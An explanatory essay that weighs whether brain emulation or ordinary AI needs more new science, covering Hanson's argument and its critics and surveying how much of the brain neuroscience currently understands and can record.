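# Brain Emulation or Ordinary AI: Which Needs the Harder Science, and How Much of the Brain Is Understood

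## Two routes to a thinking machine and what each requires

Brain emulation means running a brain as a computer program. Scientists would scan a brain in fine detail, write equations for its cells, and have a computer calculate what those cells do from moment to moment. Ordinary AI is software that does mental work without copying a brain. Either route could in principle give a computer the abilities of a person. Emulation relies on biology, because scientists have to understand brain cells well enough to describe them with equations, while ordinary AI relies on computer science to find programs, or ways of producing programs, that do what minds do.

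### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

Neurons are the cells that carry a nervous system's fast signals. Most signal by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Such a neuron adds up the input it receives from other neurons, and when the total passes a threshold, it fires, sending a spike down its output fibre. The spike ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, it triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

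The same wiring can behave differently from one minute to the next. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, change the way many neurons or synapses respond, often for seconds or longer. Activity also causes lasting changes in synapses and neurons, called plasticity, which neuroscientists think underlie learning. A connectome therefore leaves out a good deal of what a brain was doing when it was preserved. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also count ion concentrations and the density of receptors (the molecules that detect chemical signals) as part of a brain's state.

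Four animals come up often in this field. The figures below are from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole subject, and from its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*, 1 mm long) | about 300 | about 6,200 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per cubic millimetre of cortex |
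| Human | about 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The number of neurons rises roughly 500-fold from worm to fly, roughly 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. The worm also differs from the other animals in that only a few of its neurons seem to spike, while the rest pass on smoothly varying voltages. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 139,255 neurons in a single adult female fly.

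The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to counts from four male brains, which are consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Five female brains, counted by the same technique in Roberto Lent's laboratory, had 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure. The dispute hardly matters for comparing the two routes, because the highest of these numbers is only about 1.6 times the lowest.

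### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means making one machine behave like another by reproducing the other's low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains in their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, and distinguished emulation from simulation, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues keep. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at some chosen level of detail.

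Sandberg and Bostrom also put this in symbols. Suppose a system has a state x that changes at each step by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once we relabel the states of one system, one for one, as states of the other. Matching outputs that come only from the choice of G do not count as emulation.

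A strict reading of the definition would rule out emulating a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the copy's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

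Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. Training on the diary cannot recover the state of the brain that wrote it, because the diary contains far too little information to determine that state.

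Copying a particular person's mind requires an emulation, but a simulation, or a system that resembles no human at all, could do human-level work. A program can draft a contract, for example, without anybody's childhood memories. The meaning of "brain simulation" is also unsettled. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, calls language models widely successful brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he writes that they are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's.

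### What an emulation needs

To emulate a particular brain, researchers need recordings of its living neurons, a scan of its structure, a model of each kind of cell, and enough computing power to run the emulation.

The recordings have to come before the scan, because scanning destroys the brain. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time. Researchers can also engineer neurons to make a protein that glows with activity, then film them through a microscope. This covers far more cells, but usually too slowly to separate single spikes. Modellers use part of the data for parameter fitting, adjusting the unknown numbers in a model until its output matches the measurements, and keep the rest to test the model. Passive recordings often cannot determine these numbers, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so experimenters also need to switch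 chosen neurons on or off and measure the effect. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually at the same time. The best efforts reach about 80% in zebrafish larvae and about half in the worm.

To scan the brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images show the wiring well but very little of the chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels (pores that let current through the membrane) a cell has. These details affect how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

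A cell model is a set of equations that gives a cell's output and changes of state from its inputs. A simple one treats the neuron as a single point that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. An elaborate one divides the cell into compartments and tracks the current through its ion channels. It is unclear how many different models a brain would take. The fly map that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe lists more than 8,400 cell types, whereas a 2019 review, *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, gives an estimate of 2,500 to 5,000 for the adult mammalian nervous system. The counts probably differ because researchers used different criteria to separate types, and because the fly researchers had a finished map to sort, rather than because flies have more kinds of neuron than mammals. Many types may also share the same equations and differ only in their parameter values.

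Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and about 10 billion billion operations a second. Memory and the speed of the links between chips would become limits before processing power did. A brain also needs something to sense and move, so Sandberg and Bostrom add a simulated body, and perhaps a simulated environment, to the requirements.

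### The minimal brain emulation

How much of this must a model have before it deserves the name? Zanichelli and colleagues propose a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. The model must:

- cover approximately all the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons;
- run at the timescale of spiking.

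The report defines "whole brain" as at least 90% of neurons, while the website defines it as at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches the animal is measured separately.

The list omits plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model that could never form a memory might qualify. Schons uses a stricter standard. What he calls a biologically faithful emulation must grow and prune its connections, include interacting neuromodulators, divide each neuron into compartments and control a virtual body. By his account, no existing brain model is fully biologically accurate.

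A model needs more than size to meet the minimum criteria for brain emulation. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so the model lacks a synapse-level connectome and fails the second criterion.

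### Understanding the parts without the whole

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulating a brain requires understanding its parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole. Much of the case for emulation rests on this claim. Researchers would need a database of the low-level facts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they could build the emulation without knowing why a patch of cortex is organised as it is or how intelligence comes out of it.

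The video script *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* uses an old handheld games console to show how this could work. Someone who wants to play the console's games on a laptop could study a game, guess its rules and write a new program that plays the same way. Alternatively, they could write an emulator, a program that carries out each instruction exactly as the console's processor would, so that the game's code runs unchanged. The emulator's writer must know what every instruction does to the memory, but does not need to know why the monsters in the game move as they do. In brain emulation, the cell models play the role of the processor and the scan plays the role of the game cartridge. The economist Robin Hanson drew much the same comparison in an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

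The roadmap gives the example of rhythmic, synchronised firing across the brain, which may help it bind separate features into one concept. If this rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will produce it, even if the modellers don't know about it.

A game console is easier to emulate than a brain because engineers designed it so that small fluctuations in the current don't change whether a bit is 0 or 1. An emulator can therefore ignore the electronics. No one designed the brain to allow this. Brain emulation requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that above some level of detail, what happens doesn't depend on the finer details below. A laser has this property, since its light can be predicted without tracking each atom, but a turbulent fluid does not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible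 if the brain has no such level.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven possible levels of modelling, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Models at lower levels need more computing but less understanding of how the brain works. In an informal poll, participants at the workshop that led to the paper favoured the range from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. According to the paper, researchers would still need some understanding of brain function to recognise which data matter and to tell whether a finished emulation is working.

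### Ordinary AI

Ordinary AI starts from the task. Programmers either write the rules by hand or choose a general structure and let a training procedure set its internal numbers, called weights, from examples. A language model, for instance, begins with random weights, and training adjusts them until its predictions match real text. Training requires examples or some way of scoring attempts, a structure that can learn the task, and computing power, but no brain scan or cell models. Some ordinary AI is brain-inspired, meaning that it borrows a principle found in brains without copying any brain. According to Schons, though, the "neural networks" of machine learning have very little in common with brain tissue. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to knowing the weights of an artificial network, since in both cases people can have every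 number and still be unable to explain how the system works.

### Three questions about which route is easier

"Easier" can mean that a route needs less new knowledge, that it costs less, or that it arrives first. People who argue about emulation and AI often shift between these meanings, and which route is easier can depend on the meaning used.

Brain emulation can be held back by cost or by missing knowledge. Researchers already know how to slice, image and trace a mouse brain, but a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which Schons cites, estimated that having people proofread the tracing would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has, but there is still no great computer model of a worm because modellers lack the measurements needed to set the model's numbers correctly.

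Which route succeeds first depends on effort as well as difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 counting neighbouring fields. If ordinary AI reaches human-level ability first, part of the reason may be that far more people and money went into it, so its success would be weak evidence that it needed less new science. A clear goal doesn't guarantee an early finish either. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had a well-defined target, while AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

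## The argument that brain cells are easier to model than minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years in AI research, is the best-known defender of the view that emulation needs less new knowledge than ordinary AI. He put the case most directly in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The post carries no date, but Hanson mentions a fresh burst of excitement about AI and calls the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky his former co-blogger. Yudkowsky left the blog in 2009, so the post probably comes from the 2010s. The argument runs as follows:

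1. Each route requires people to understand something well enough to build a working replacement for it.
2. Ordinary AI has to replace the whole brain, which means finding algorithms that can stand in for nearly everything useful that a brain does.
3. Emulation has to replace only brain cells, and only what they do for the brain: take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. A cell model can ignore how the cell reproduces or defends itself.
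4. Emulation also needs scans and computers, but the simpler the cells are, the less detail there is to scan and compute.
5. Which route is easier therefore depends mainly on whether cells or whole brains are simpler to model.

Hanson expects brain cells to be easier to model than minds. When he wrote, many people expected rapid progress in AI, while few neuroscientists publicly expected emulation soon. He pointed out that anyone who holds both expectations must think we will find a substitute for the brain before we find one for its cells. The post's title is meant to make that view sound odd.

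### The 1994 version

The idea goes back to *If Uploads Come First*, an essay in the magazine *Extropy* in which Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if computers matched the power of the human brain before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. He thought this rather likely, though he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. Neuroscientists might by then have learned to model "small brain units", which could be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, while still knowing little about how the brain is organised on a larger scale. The model would only have to describe how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others.

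Hanson had two reasons for thinking such a model exists. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so a unit has limited internal states and responds only to what reaches it. Brain states are also stable against small disturbances, so small errors in the model should not matter. He added that the model might be hard to find, and he expected models that fell slightly short to go mad, for example because they got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong. So even in 1994, he thought a model of small units had to include more than spikes.

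Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom Hanson thanks for comments on the essay, had compared the routes a year earlier in *The Age of Robots* and was more pessimistic about the biology. He thought imitating nervous systems directly was very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is tedious. He also estimated that AI had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem, and he expected the fastest progress to come from robotics.

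In the 1994 essay, Hanson described only what follows if AI is hard. By the time of *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about a future economy of emulated people, he was forecasting that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when the first emulations arrived.

### How a mind could have the simpler model

Hanson's argument is about models, and a model of a whole can be simpler than a model of its parts. He accepts that a brain itself can't be simpler than its cells, because it contains them.

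Let C be the size of the smallest set of cell models good enough for an emulation, and M the size of the smallest program that can do a mind's work on a computer people could actually build. Hanson's bet is that C is smaller than M. Let D be the data from the scan. A finished emulation consists of cell models and scan data, and it does a mind's work, so it is itself one of the programs that M ranges over. Apart from a little code to join the pieces:

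M ≤ C + D

This sets an upper bound on M, but a very high one, because D for a human brain would be something like a petabyte. M could be anywhere below that bound, including well below C.

To emulate a person doing long division, we would need good models of every type of cell involved, but a pocket calculator can do it without any of them, probably by a much simpler method than the brain's. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made this comparison and suggested that general intelligence might be like arithmetic. Hanson says this would require brains to be far more complex than their best substitutes, while the best substitutes for cells would have to be almost as complex as the cells themselves. He finds that combination unlikely. Evolution strongly favored brains that used fewer resources, so people would have to find a simple design that evolution missed.

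This is weaker evidence than it looks, because evolution doesn't start from scratch. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that evolution had built the brain largely by leaving old, complex systems alone and wrapping new modules around them. Such a search can easily miss a simple design that is very different from the one it started with.

Hanson's better argument is about the variety of things people do. By "intelligence" he means roughly being mentally better, and he sees no reason why that should be a simple property. Even if each task has a simple solution, a system that does all of them may be complex. In a list of his reasons on the website of the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he compares brains to ecosystems, cities and economies, where the overall architecture matters less than having many details that work well. If that is right, there is no short program that would produce intelligence. By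 contrast, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is mainly a general learning system rather than a collection of specialised modules that evolved separately. If so, someone who found the learning method would not have to work out each skill.

In a mailing-list exchange in March 2016, Rafal Smigrodzki (2016, *sciam blog article*) argued that the cortex probably runs one fairly uniform algorithm, whereas the midbrain and the structures below it are complicated and wired in detail by genes. Hanson agreed that some parts might be simple and might even fill most of the brain. But he said the remaining parts could still take a long time to replace, because even 100 megabytes of code can hold a lot of complexity if nobody wrote it to be read. Smigrodzki answered that an AI designer can skip the complicated parts, which control gut movement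 and have little to do with rocket science. This seems right for rocket science but is less obvious for jobs that depend on motivation or on reading other people's moods, and Hanson's claim covers those jobs too.

Smigrodzki also raised the speed of experiments, which Hanson's comparison leaves out. He had spent several years on a failed search for genes that wire part of the brain. By his account, altering a mouse and measuring the effect takes from six months to a couple of years, while a programmer can change code and see the first results in five minutes. He estimated the programmer's advantage in time and cost at about four orders of magnitude, and concluded that general AI would arrive long before anyone uploaded a mouse. If he is right, ordinary AI could come first even if C is smaller than M, because programmers can make thousands of failed attempts for each one that a neuroscientist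 makes.

### What eyes, ears and other organs show

Hanson offers two kinds of evidence that C is small. First, researchers have emulated some parts of the brain, such as those that first process sight and sound, and the cells there seem to do something pretty simple for the brain. Second, most cells in most other organs do something simple for the body. A muscle cell, for example, has intricate chemistry, but its function is to contract.

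The sensory examples are unrepresentative because they come from early sight and hearing, where experimenters can control the input most exactly and have a good idea what the output is for. If simple models fail for cells deeper in the brain, a list of successes will omit those cells and look just as encouraging.

A second problem came out in a January 2011 debate between Hanson and the writer Timothy B. Lee. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. These devices work well enough without a detailed simulation of the ear's physics. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, answered that engineers started from the ear's function, which is to turn sound into electrical signals, rather than scanning an ear and copying it. Electronics had been able to do that for more than a century, so the engineers built a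 device that does it in a quite different way.

Lee is right about this. An artificial ear replaces the function of an organ and ignores its cells, which is how ordinary AI proceeds. An artificial heart is likewise a pump with no model heart cells. Replacement organs do show that a device can do an organ's job without nearly all of the biology, but this is evidence for a small M at least as much as for a small C. However, engineers knew what an ear and a heart were for before they started, and Lee doubts that anyone can write a similar specification for the brain.

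### Chips have a digital layer and cells may not

The main objection to Hanson is that brain cells may have no simple description. A games console is easy to emulate because its engineers kept the logic separate from the physics. Lee, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, adds that a computer comes with a specification, which sets out the only details another machine has to reproduce. An emulator can copy the computer exactly because it reimplements the exact mathematical model on which the engineers based the hardware. Neurons have no specification, so modellers have to judge for themselves which details matter. Lee expects their small mistakes to compound when they connect billions of cells, as errors do in a long-range weather forecast.

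Ari Schulman made a related argument in The New Atlantis after IBM researchers announced a "cat-scale" brain simulation in 2009. He gave the example of a simple computer that stores symbols on a tape, either by magnetising it or by marking it with patches of paint. Both kinds of tape have magnetic properties and a colour, and we can tell which to ignore only if we know how the symbols are encoded. IBM's team had in effect assumed an encoding for the brain. They treated the neuron as the basic unit, its electrical spike as all that mattered about it, and the synaptic connections as the program. Schulman complained that they did not justify leaving out the rest. He wrote that low-level errors might cancel out as noise or add up to wildly different behaviour, and that no one knew which.

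The physicist Richard Jones took the objection furthest, in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He later collected his writing on transhumanism in an e-book, *Against Transhumanism*. Jones argues that the brain has no clean digital layer, and that there is no reason to expect one in something that evolved. A chip's hardware stays the same while its data change, but processing information in a brain alters the hardware, as connections form and disappear and synapses strengthen and weaken. These changes happen as large molecules change shape in response to their surroundings. Jones concludes that the basic unit of information processing in biology is the molecule, rather than the neuron or the synapse. Models at the level of neurons have to summarise this chemistry in equations. The numbers in those equations vary from place to place and over time, and experimenters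 can't measure them in a living brain.

If Jones is right, C is enormous and the comparison goes against Hanson. Modeling cells instead of minds would gain nothing if each cell needed a model of its molecules.

### Hanson's reply about signals

Hanson answers that Lee and Jones overlook the brain's function, which is to process signals. A signal processor is a device that maintains a particular relation between inputs and outputs. Any physical device has vastly more degrees of freedom (independent ways in which it can vary) than the signals it handles. If those extra variations affected the signals, the device would not work, so its design must decouple the signals from nearly everything else. The weather lacks this decoupling because it never had to process signals, but natural selection has worked on brains for millions of years, so Hanson expects to find it there.

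In symbols, let s stand for the variables in a cell that carry signals, z for all its other variables, and I for its input. Then:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), I) + e

where e is the disturbance that z causes. Hanson's claim is that e is small in any working signal processor, so modellers can drop z and need only find s and f. He notes one exception, which is that some devices make deliberate use of random noise. That is no obstacle, because a computer can easily generate noise of its own.

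He also points out that people still function after a knock on the head, and can do most of the work in most jobs while on moderate doses of drugs designed to interfere with neurotransmitters. An emulation no better than a person on such drugs would be good enough for him, since he wants a substitute worker, not an exact replica. This answers Lee's comparison to the weather fairly well, because a weather model that gets next month's rain wrong can still produce realistic weather. One of Lee's readers made a similar point about emulation, saying it hardly matters whether the copy chooses cornflakes or porridge three months from now.

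The evidence from drugs is less convincing. A drug disturbs one part of the brain's chemistry while the rest can still compensate. A model without the chemistry would also lack that compensation.

Lee's second reply used proteins as an example. Biologists knew the sequences and the chemistry, but he thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. That forecast failed, because by 2022 DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted shapes for most known proteins. AlphaFold learned from known structures to go from the sequence to the final shape, without following the atoms as a protein folds. So Lee had a point that knowing the small-scale rules doesn't make the large-scale result easy to calculate, but he didn't foresee that ordinary AI would avoid the calculation, which is the kind of shortcut that would make M small.

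In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered Jones's points one at a time. He wrote that engineers already have programmable chips whose wiring the data can change, and that most people who expect emulation to work also expect the scan to record a good deal of chemistry. He argued that anyone could call the molecule the basic unit of bones, muscles or lungs, yet people have understood and replaced parts of the body without modelling molecules. He added that evolution does design, and that it uses modules, most obviously organs. One reader of the exchange replied that organs are abstractions like the pages of a book, real divisions that don't help anyone who wants to emulate the contents.

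Another reader raised a more awkward case, in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure programmable chips to process signals. Although the chips were built for digital logic, the resulting circuits had no digital layer and depended on stray electrical effects that an engineer would have suppressed. The case shows that selection for a function doesn't guarantee a clean separation between signal processing and the underlying physics. It is uncertain how far this applies to brains, because a circuit that evolves on one chip in a steady laboratory has little to gain by ignoring stray effects, whereas a brain has to work through fevers, injuries and growth.

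In a 2012 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan attacked the argument's starting point, calling Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies". A reader of Overcoming Bias, trying to clarify Caplan's objection, observed that only a perfect, or pure, signal processor must decouple its signals from everything else. Brains also regulate hormones, grow, and repair themselves. The more these processes use the same molecules that carry signals, the less decoupling we should expect.

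Hanson and Jones may both be partly right. Decoupling is a good reason to think most of what happens in a cell is irrelevant to its signals, but it doesn't show that the relevant part is simple or consists of voltages and spikes. A typical animal cell has around 100 trillion atoms. If only one in a billion of its degrees of freedom mattered, a model would still need more than 100,000 variables per cell. Hanson concedes that nobody knows how many signal dimensions a brain has, and the more there are, the harder emulation becomes.

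### Scanning does not get cheap when cells are simple

Hanson's argument also assumes that simpler cell models require less scanning and computing. This is partly true. If a neuron's behaviour depends on a few numbers, a scan needn't record every receptor and ion channel, and a computer has fewer equations to solve.

Even if each neuron were no more than a switch with a threshold, an emulation would still need to know which neurons connect to which. The fibres are so thin that technicians would have to scan and trace the whole brain at nanometre resolution. A better theory of the cell, even one proving that neurons are simple, would not reduce the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome, though better tracing software could.

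Emulation also has a minimum computing requirement. Storing one byte for the strength of each synapse in a human brain would take between 100 terabytes and a petabyte, and solving the equations for each cell would take more computing.

So the scaling premise fails as a claim about money. Even with very simple cell models, emulation could cost more than ordinary AI or arrive later. The premise holds up better as a claim about knowledge, because researchers already know how to slice and trace tissue but still lack adequate models for most cells. Hanson's step from "simpler to model" to "easier" works only if "easier" means needing less new science.

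### Measuring cell models and programs

To find the smallest cell model that works, researchers could start with a simple model, give it the same inputs as a real neuron and compare the outputs, then add chemistry a layer at a time. The results would favour Hanson if the predictions stopped improving after a few dozen numbers per cell type, and Jones if every added layer still helped. The test has to run for hours or days, because a model can predict the next second of spikes well and still miss the later effects of neuromodulators and plasticity. It also has to include networks, since an error that looks harmless in one cell may grow when thousands of copies drive one another. The number of different models a brain needs matters too.

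Measuring M requires some care because a trained AI system includes both the code people write to set up its structure and training, and the weights that training produces, which can be millions of times larger than the code. An emulation similarly consists of cell models and scan data. Counting the weights against AI would be unfair without also counting the scan data against emulation. Since the question is how much people have to understand, the fair comparison is between the cell models and the training code.

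The range of work a program can do matters as much as its size. Hanson expects a system that does everything people do to be complex even if each task is simple. Needing a separate, laboriously built program for every job would support his view, while finding one short training recipe that produced programs for most jobs would count heavily against it. Any measure of a program's size should also include whatever the program relies on. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that a wheel looks simpler than a leg but needs flat roads to run on and factories to replace it, while a leg grows and repairs itself. Likewise, if a program works only while people prepare its inputs and correct its mistakes, human brains are still doing part of the job.

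## How much of the brain is understood

Hanson's argument lets neuroscientists stay ignorant of how the brain works as a whole, as long as they understand its parts. But people mean several things by "understand", and emulation doesn't need all of them. A neuroscientist might claim to understand a brain circuit because she can:

- predict its activity from its inputs and its recent past;
- explain what it computes, and how;
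- control it, so that a chosen intervention has the expected effect;
- rebuild it, by making a substitute that works in its place.

It is possible to control or predict some of what a brain does without being able to explain it. Doctors have used anaesthetics to control consciousness since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about how the drugs work. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial networks, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that can forecast a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The networks contain no model of a worm neuron and do not explain what the activity is for. By extrapolation, forecasting nine times further ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

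*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a strict test of whether a brain region is understood well enough to rebuild. Researchers pass it when they can describe the region's inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other so accurately that a synthetic part could replace the region.

Emulation requires modellers to rebuild only small parts of the brain, such as cells, because the scan shows how they fit together. The cell models must also predict well in situations nobody recorded, since an emulation runs on its own output and will soon reach states that are not in the data. Experiments that control brain activity help by filling gaps that passive recordings leave. Explaining what a circuit computes is optional in principle, though it helps modellers decide which details to leave out. Ordinary AI does not require anyone to rebuild,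 predict, control or explain the brain.

### What neuroscientists know well

In *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains*, Roland (2023) calls the cell biology of brains relatively well understood, and the spike is the best example. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When input raises this voltage far enough, sodium channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Within about a millisecond the sodium channels shut, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage falls again.

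Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked this out using the squid's giant nerve fibre and published equations for it in 1952, more than twenty years before anyone recorded the current through a single channel. This is encouraging for Hanson because they found a good quantitative description without knowing the molecules. But the squid's fibre only conducts spikes. Roland points out that most of a neuron's processing happens in its dendrites, the branches that receive input, where the chemistry is much more complicated.

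Early vision is a more mixed case. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. They proposed that a neuron could detect a line by adding up input from cells that each respond to one spot along it, which is now a standard textbook example of explaining what brain cells compute. But in a 2006 book chapter, Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave a rough estimate that 85% of what this area does was still unexplained. They argued that experimenters had mostly studied the neurons that were easiest to detect, using simple patterns instead of natural scenes. This bias is real, and it also weakens Hanson's list of successfully modelled sensory areas.

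The fly's head-direction circuit is probably the best-understood circuit deeper in a brain. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported in 2015 that a patch of activity moves around a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain as the fly turns, like the needle of a compass. Landmarks keep the patch aligned with the outside world. In the dark, neurons that carry information about turning push it around the ring. Theorists had proposed circuits of this kind in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of direction. In 2017 Jayaraman's group used light to start a new patch at a place they chose, and the old one faded, as the theory predicts.

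So researchers can predict, explain and control this circuit. But it was unusually easy to study, because it stores a single angle and its neurons happen to lie in a ring. If those neurons had been scattered around the brain, researchers would have had to guess that they formed a compass before looking for one.

### Two lists of open problems

Olshausen and Field's chapter appeared in *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (2006), edited by Leo van Hemmen and Terrence Sejnowski. The title alludes to the 23 problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. Mathematicians can usually tell when they have solved one of Hilbert's problems, but it is harder to say when a question in neuroscience is closed. In his chapter, Gilles Laurent asked whether we shall even understand the fly's brain. Researchers have since mapped its wiring and found the circuit that tracks the fly's heading, but they still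 can't explain most of what the brain does. Another chapter was about how we recognise an object whatever its size or position. Engineers have since built networks that do this well, but it isn't settled whether the brain uses the same method.

Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at Caltech, published his own list of 23 questions in 2015. His list is easier to check because he sorted most of the questions by when he expected an answer. The University of Cambridge's *Unsolved Problems in Neuroscience* gives his headings, which run from problems that are "solved, or soon will be" to those "we may never solve". How conscious experience arises is in the last group. The table compares four of his questions about mapping and recording with the situation Zanichelli and colleagues describe in 2025.

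| Question | Adolphs's expectation in 2015 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectome of a small nervous system, like the worm's | Solved or soon | Done, with about ten worm datasets |
| Imaging a live brain of 100,000 neurons, cell by cell, at millisecond resolution | Solved or soon | Not done: about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, roughly once a second |
| Connectome of a mouse | Within 50 years | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
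| Connectome of a human | Solvable, date unknown | About one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain |

Adolphs was too optimistic about imaging, which he considered a nearly solved problem. His other questions are harder to judge. He expected the question of how we make decisions to be answered within 50 years. There are now good models of simple choices in the laboratory, but hardly anyone would call the question settled. Ten years after he published the list, the Society for Neuroscience's site still used it as the starting point for a discussion, and Neuronline's *Unanswered Questions About the Human Brain* (2025) described the brain as "only partially understood".

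Discover's *What are the unsolved problems of neuroscience* objects to the questions about complete connectomes because each individual has its own connections, and these change over time, so there will never be one complete mouse or human connectome. Even in worms, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. This objection matters less for emulation, which needs only one individual's wiring at one moment, than for understanding how brains work in general.

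Roland thinks the main problem, which lists of missing facts leave out, is that neuroscience has no theory of how neurons work together. He argues that more data won't supply one, because researchers interpret their results through concepts borrowed from engineering and psychology. He also complains that the cortex models he reviewed become inactive when they stop receiving input. A living brain sustains its own activity, awake or asleep. An emulation would have to do the same, so checking for self-sustained activity is a useful test that doesn't require a theory of what the activity is for.

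Jeff Lichtman, who maps connectomes at Harvard, is often quoted as saying that if everything there is to know about the brain were a mile, we would have walked about three inches. The remark usually circulates second-hand, as in Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why essay about Neuralink, and it isn't a measurement, since nobody knows how much there is to know about the brain. His interviews are a better guide to his view. On the Mindscape Podcast, he answered "No" when the physicist Sean Carroll asked him whether we are truly coming closer to understanding what goes on in the brain.

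Lichtman doubts that anyone will ever finish understanding the brain. He told Nautilus that there is no moment when you suddenly understand it, just as nobody suddenly "gets" New York City. In Knowable Magazine's *Q&A — Neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman*, he says that the thoughts a brain produces are less complicated than the brain itself. He adds that people have nevertheless described light very successfully, using ideas that no one would have accepted unless forced to. His pessimism is about explaining the brain, and he still maps brains. Someone who shares it could reasonably favour emulation, because copying a brain piece by piece doesn't require understanding the whole.

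### How much of a brain anyone can record

The recordings modellers need are still incomplete for every animal. One of the largest worm datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, roughly half the nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it comes from about 60 freely moving animals, each filmed for 16 minutes at 1.7 images a second. Even with so few neurons, it is difficult to keep track of which is which, because the worm's body bends and stretches as it crawls.

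Zebrafish larvae are easier to film because they are transparent. Experimenters hold the head still in a gel and scan the brain with a sheet of light. One dataset covers more than 70,000 of the roughly 100,000 neurons for about two hours, at about one image a second. Some zebrafish neurons fire in bursts of 40 to 50 spikes a second, so a single image can blur dozens of spikes together. A newer technique films voltage directly and has reached over 200 images a second, fast enough to catch individual spikes. It covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, in a single fish.

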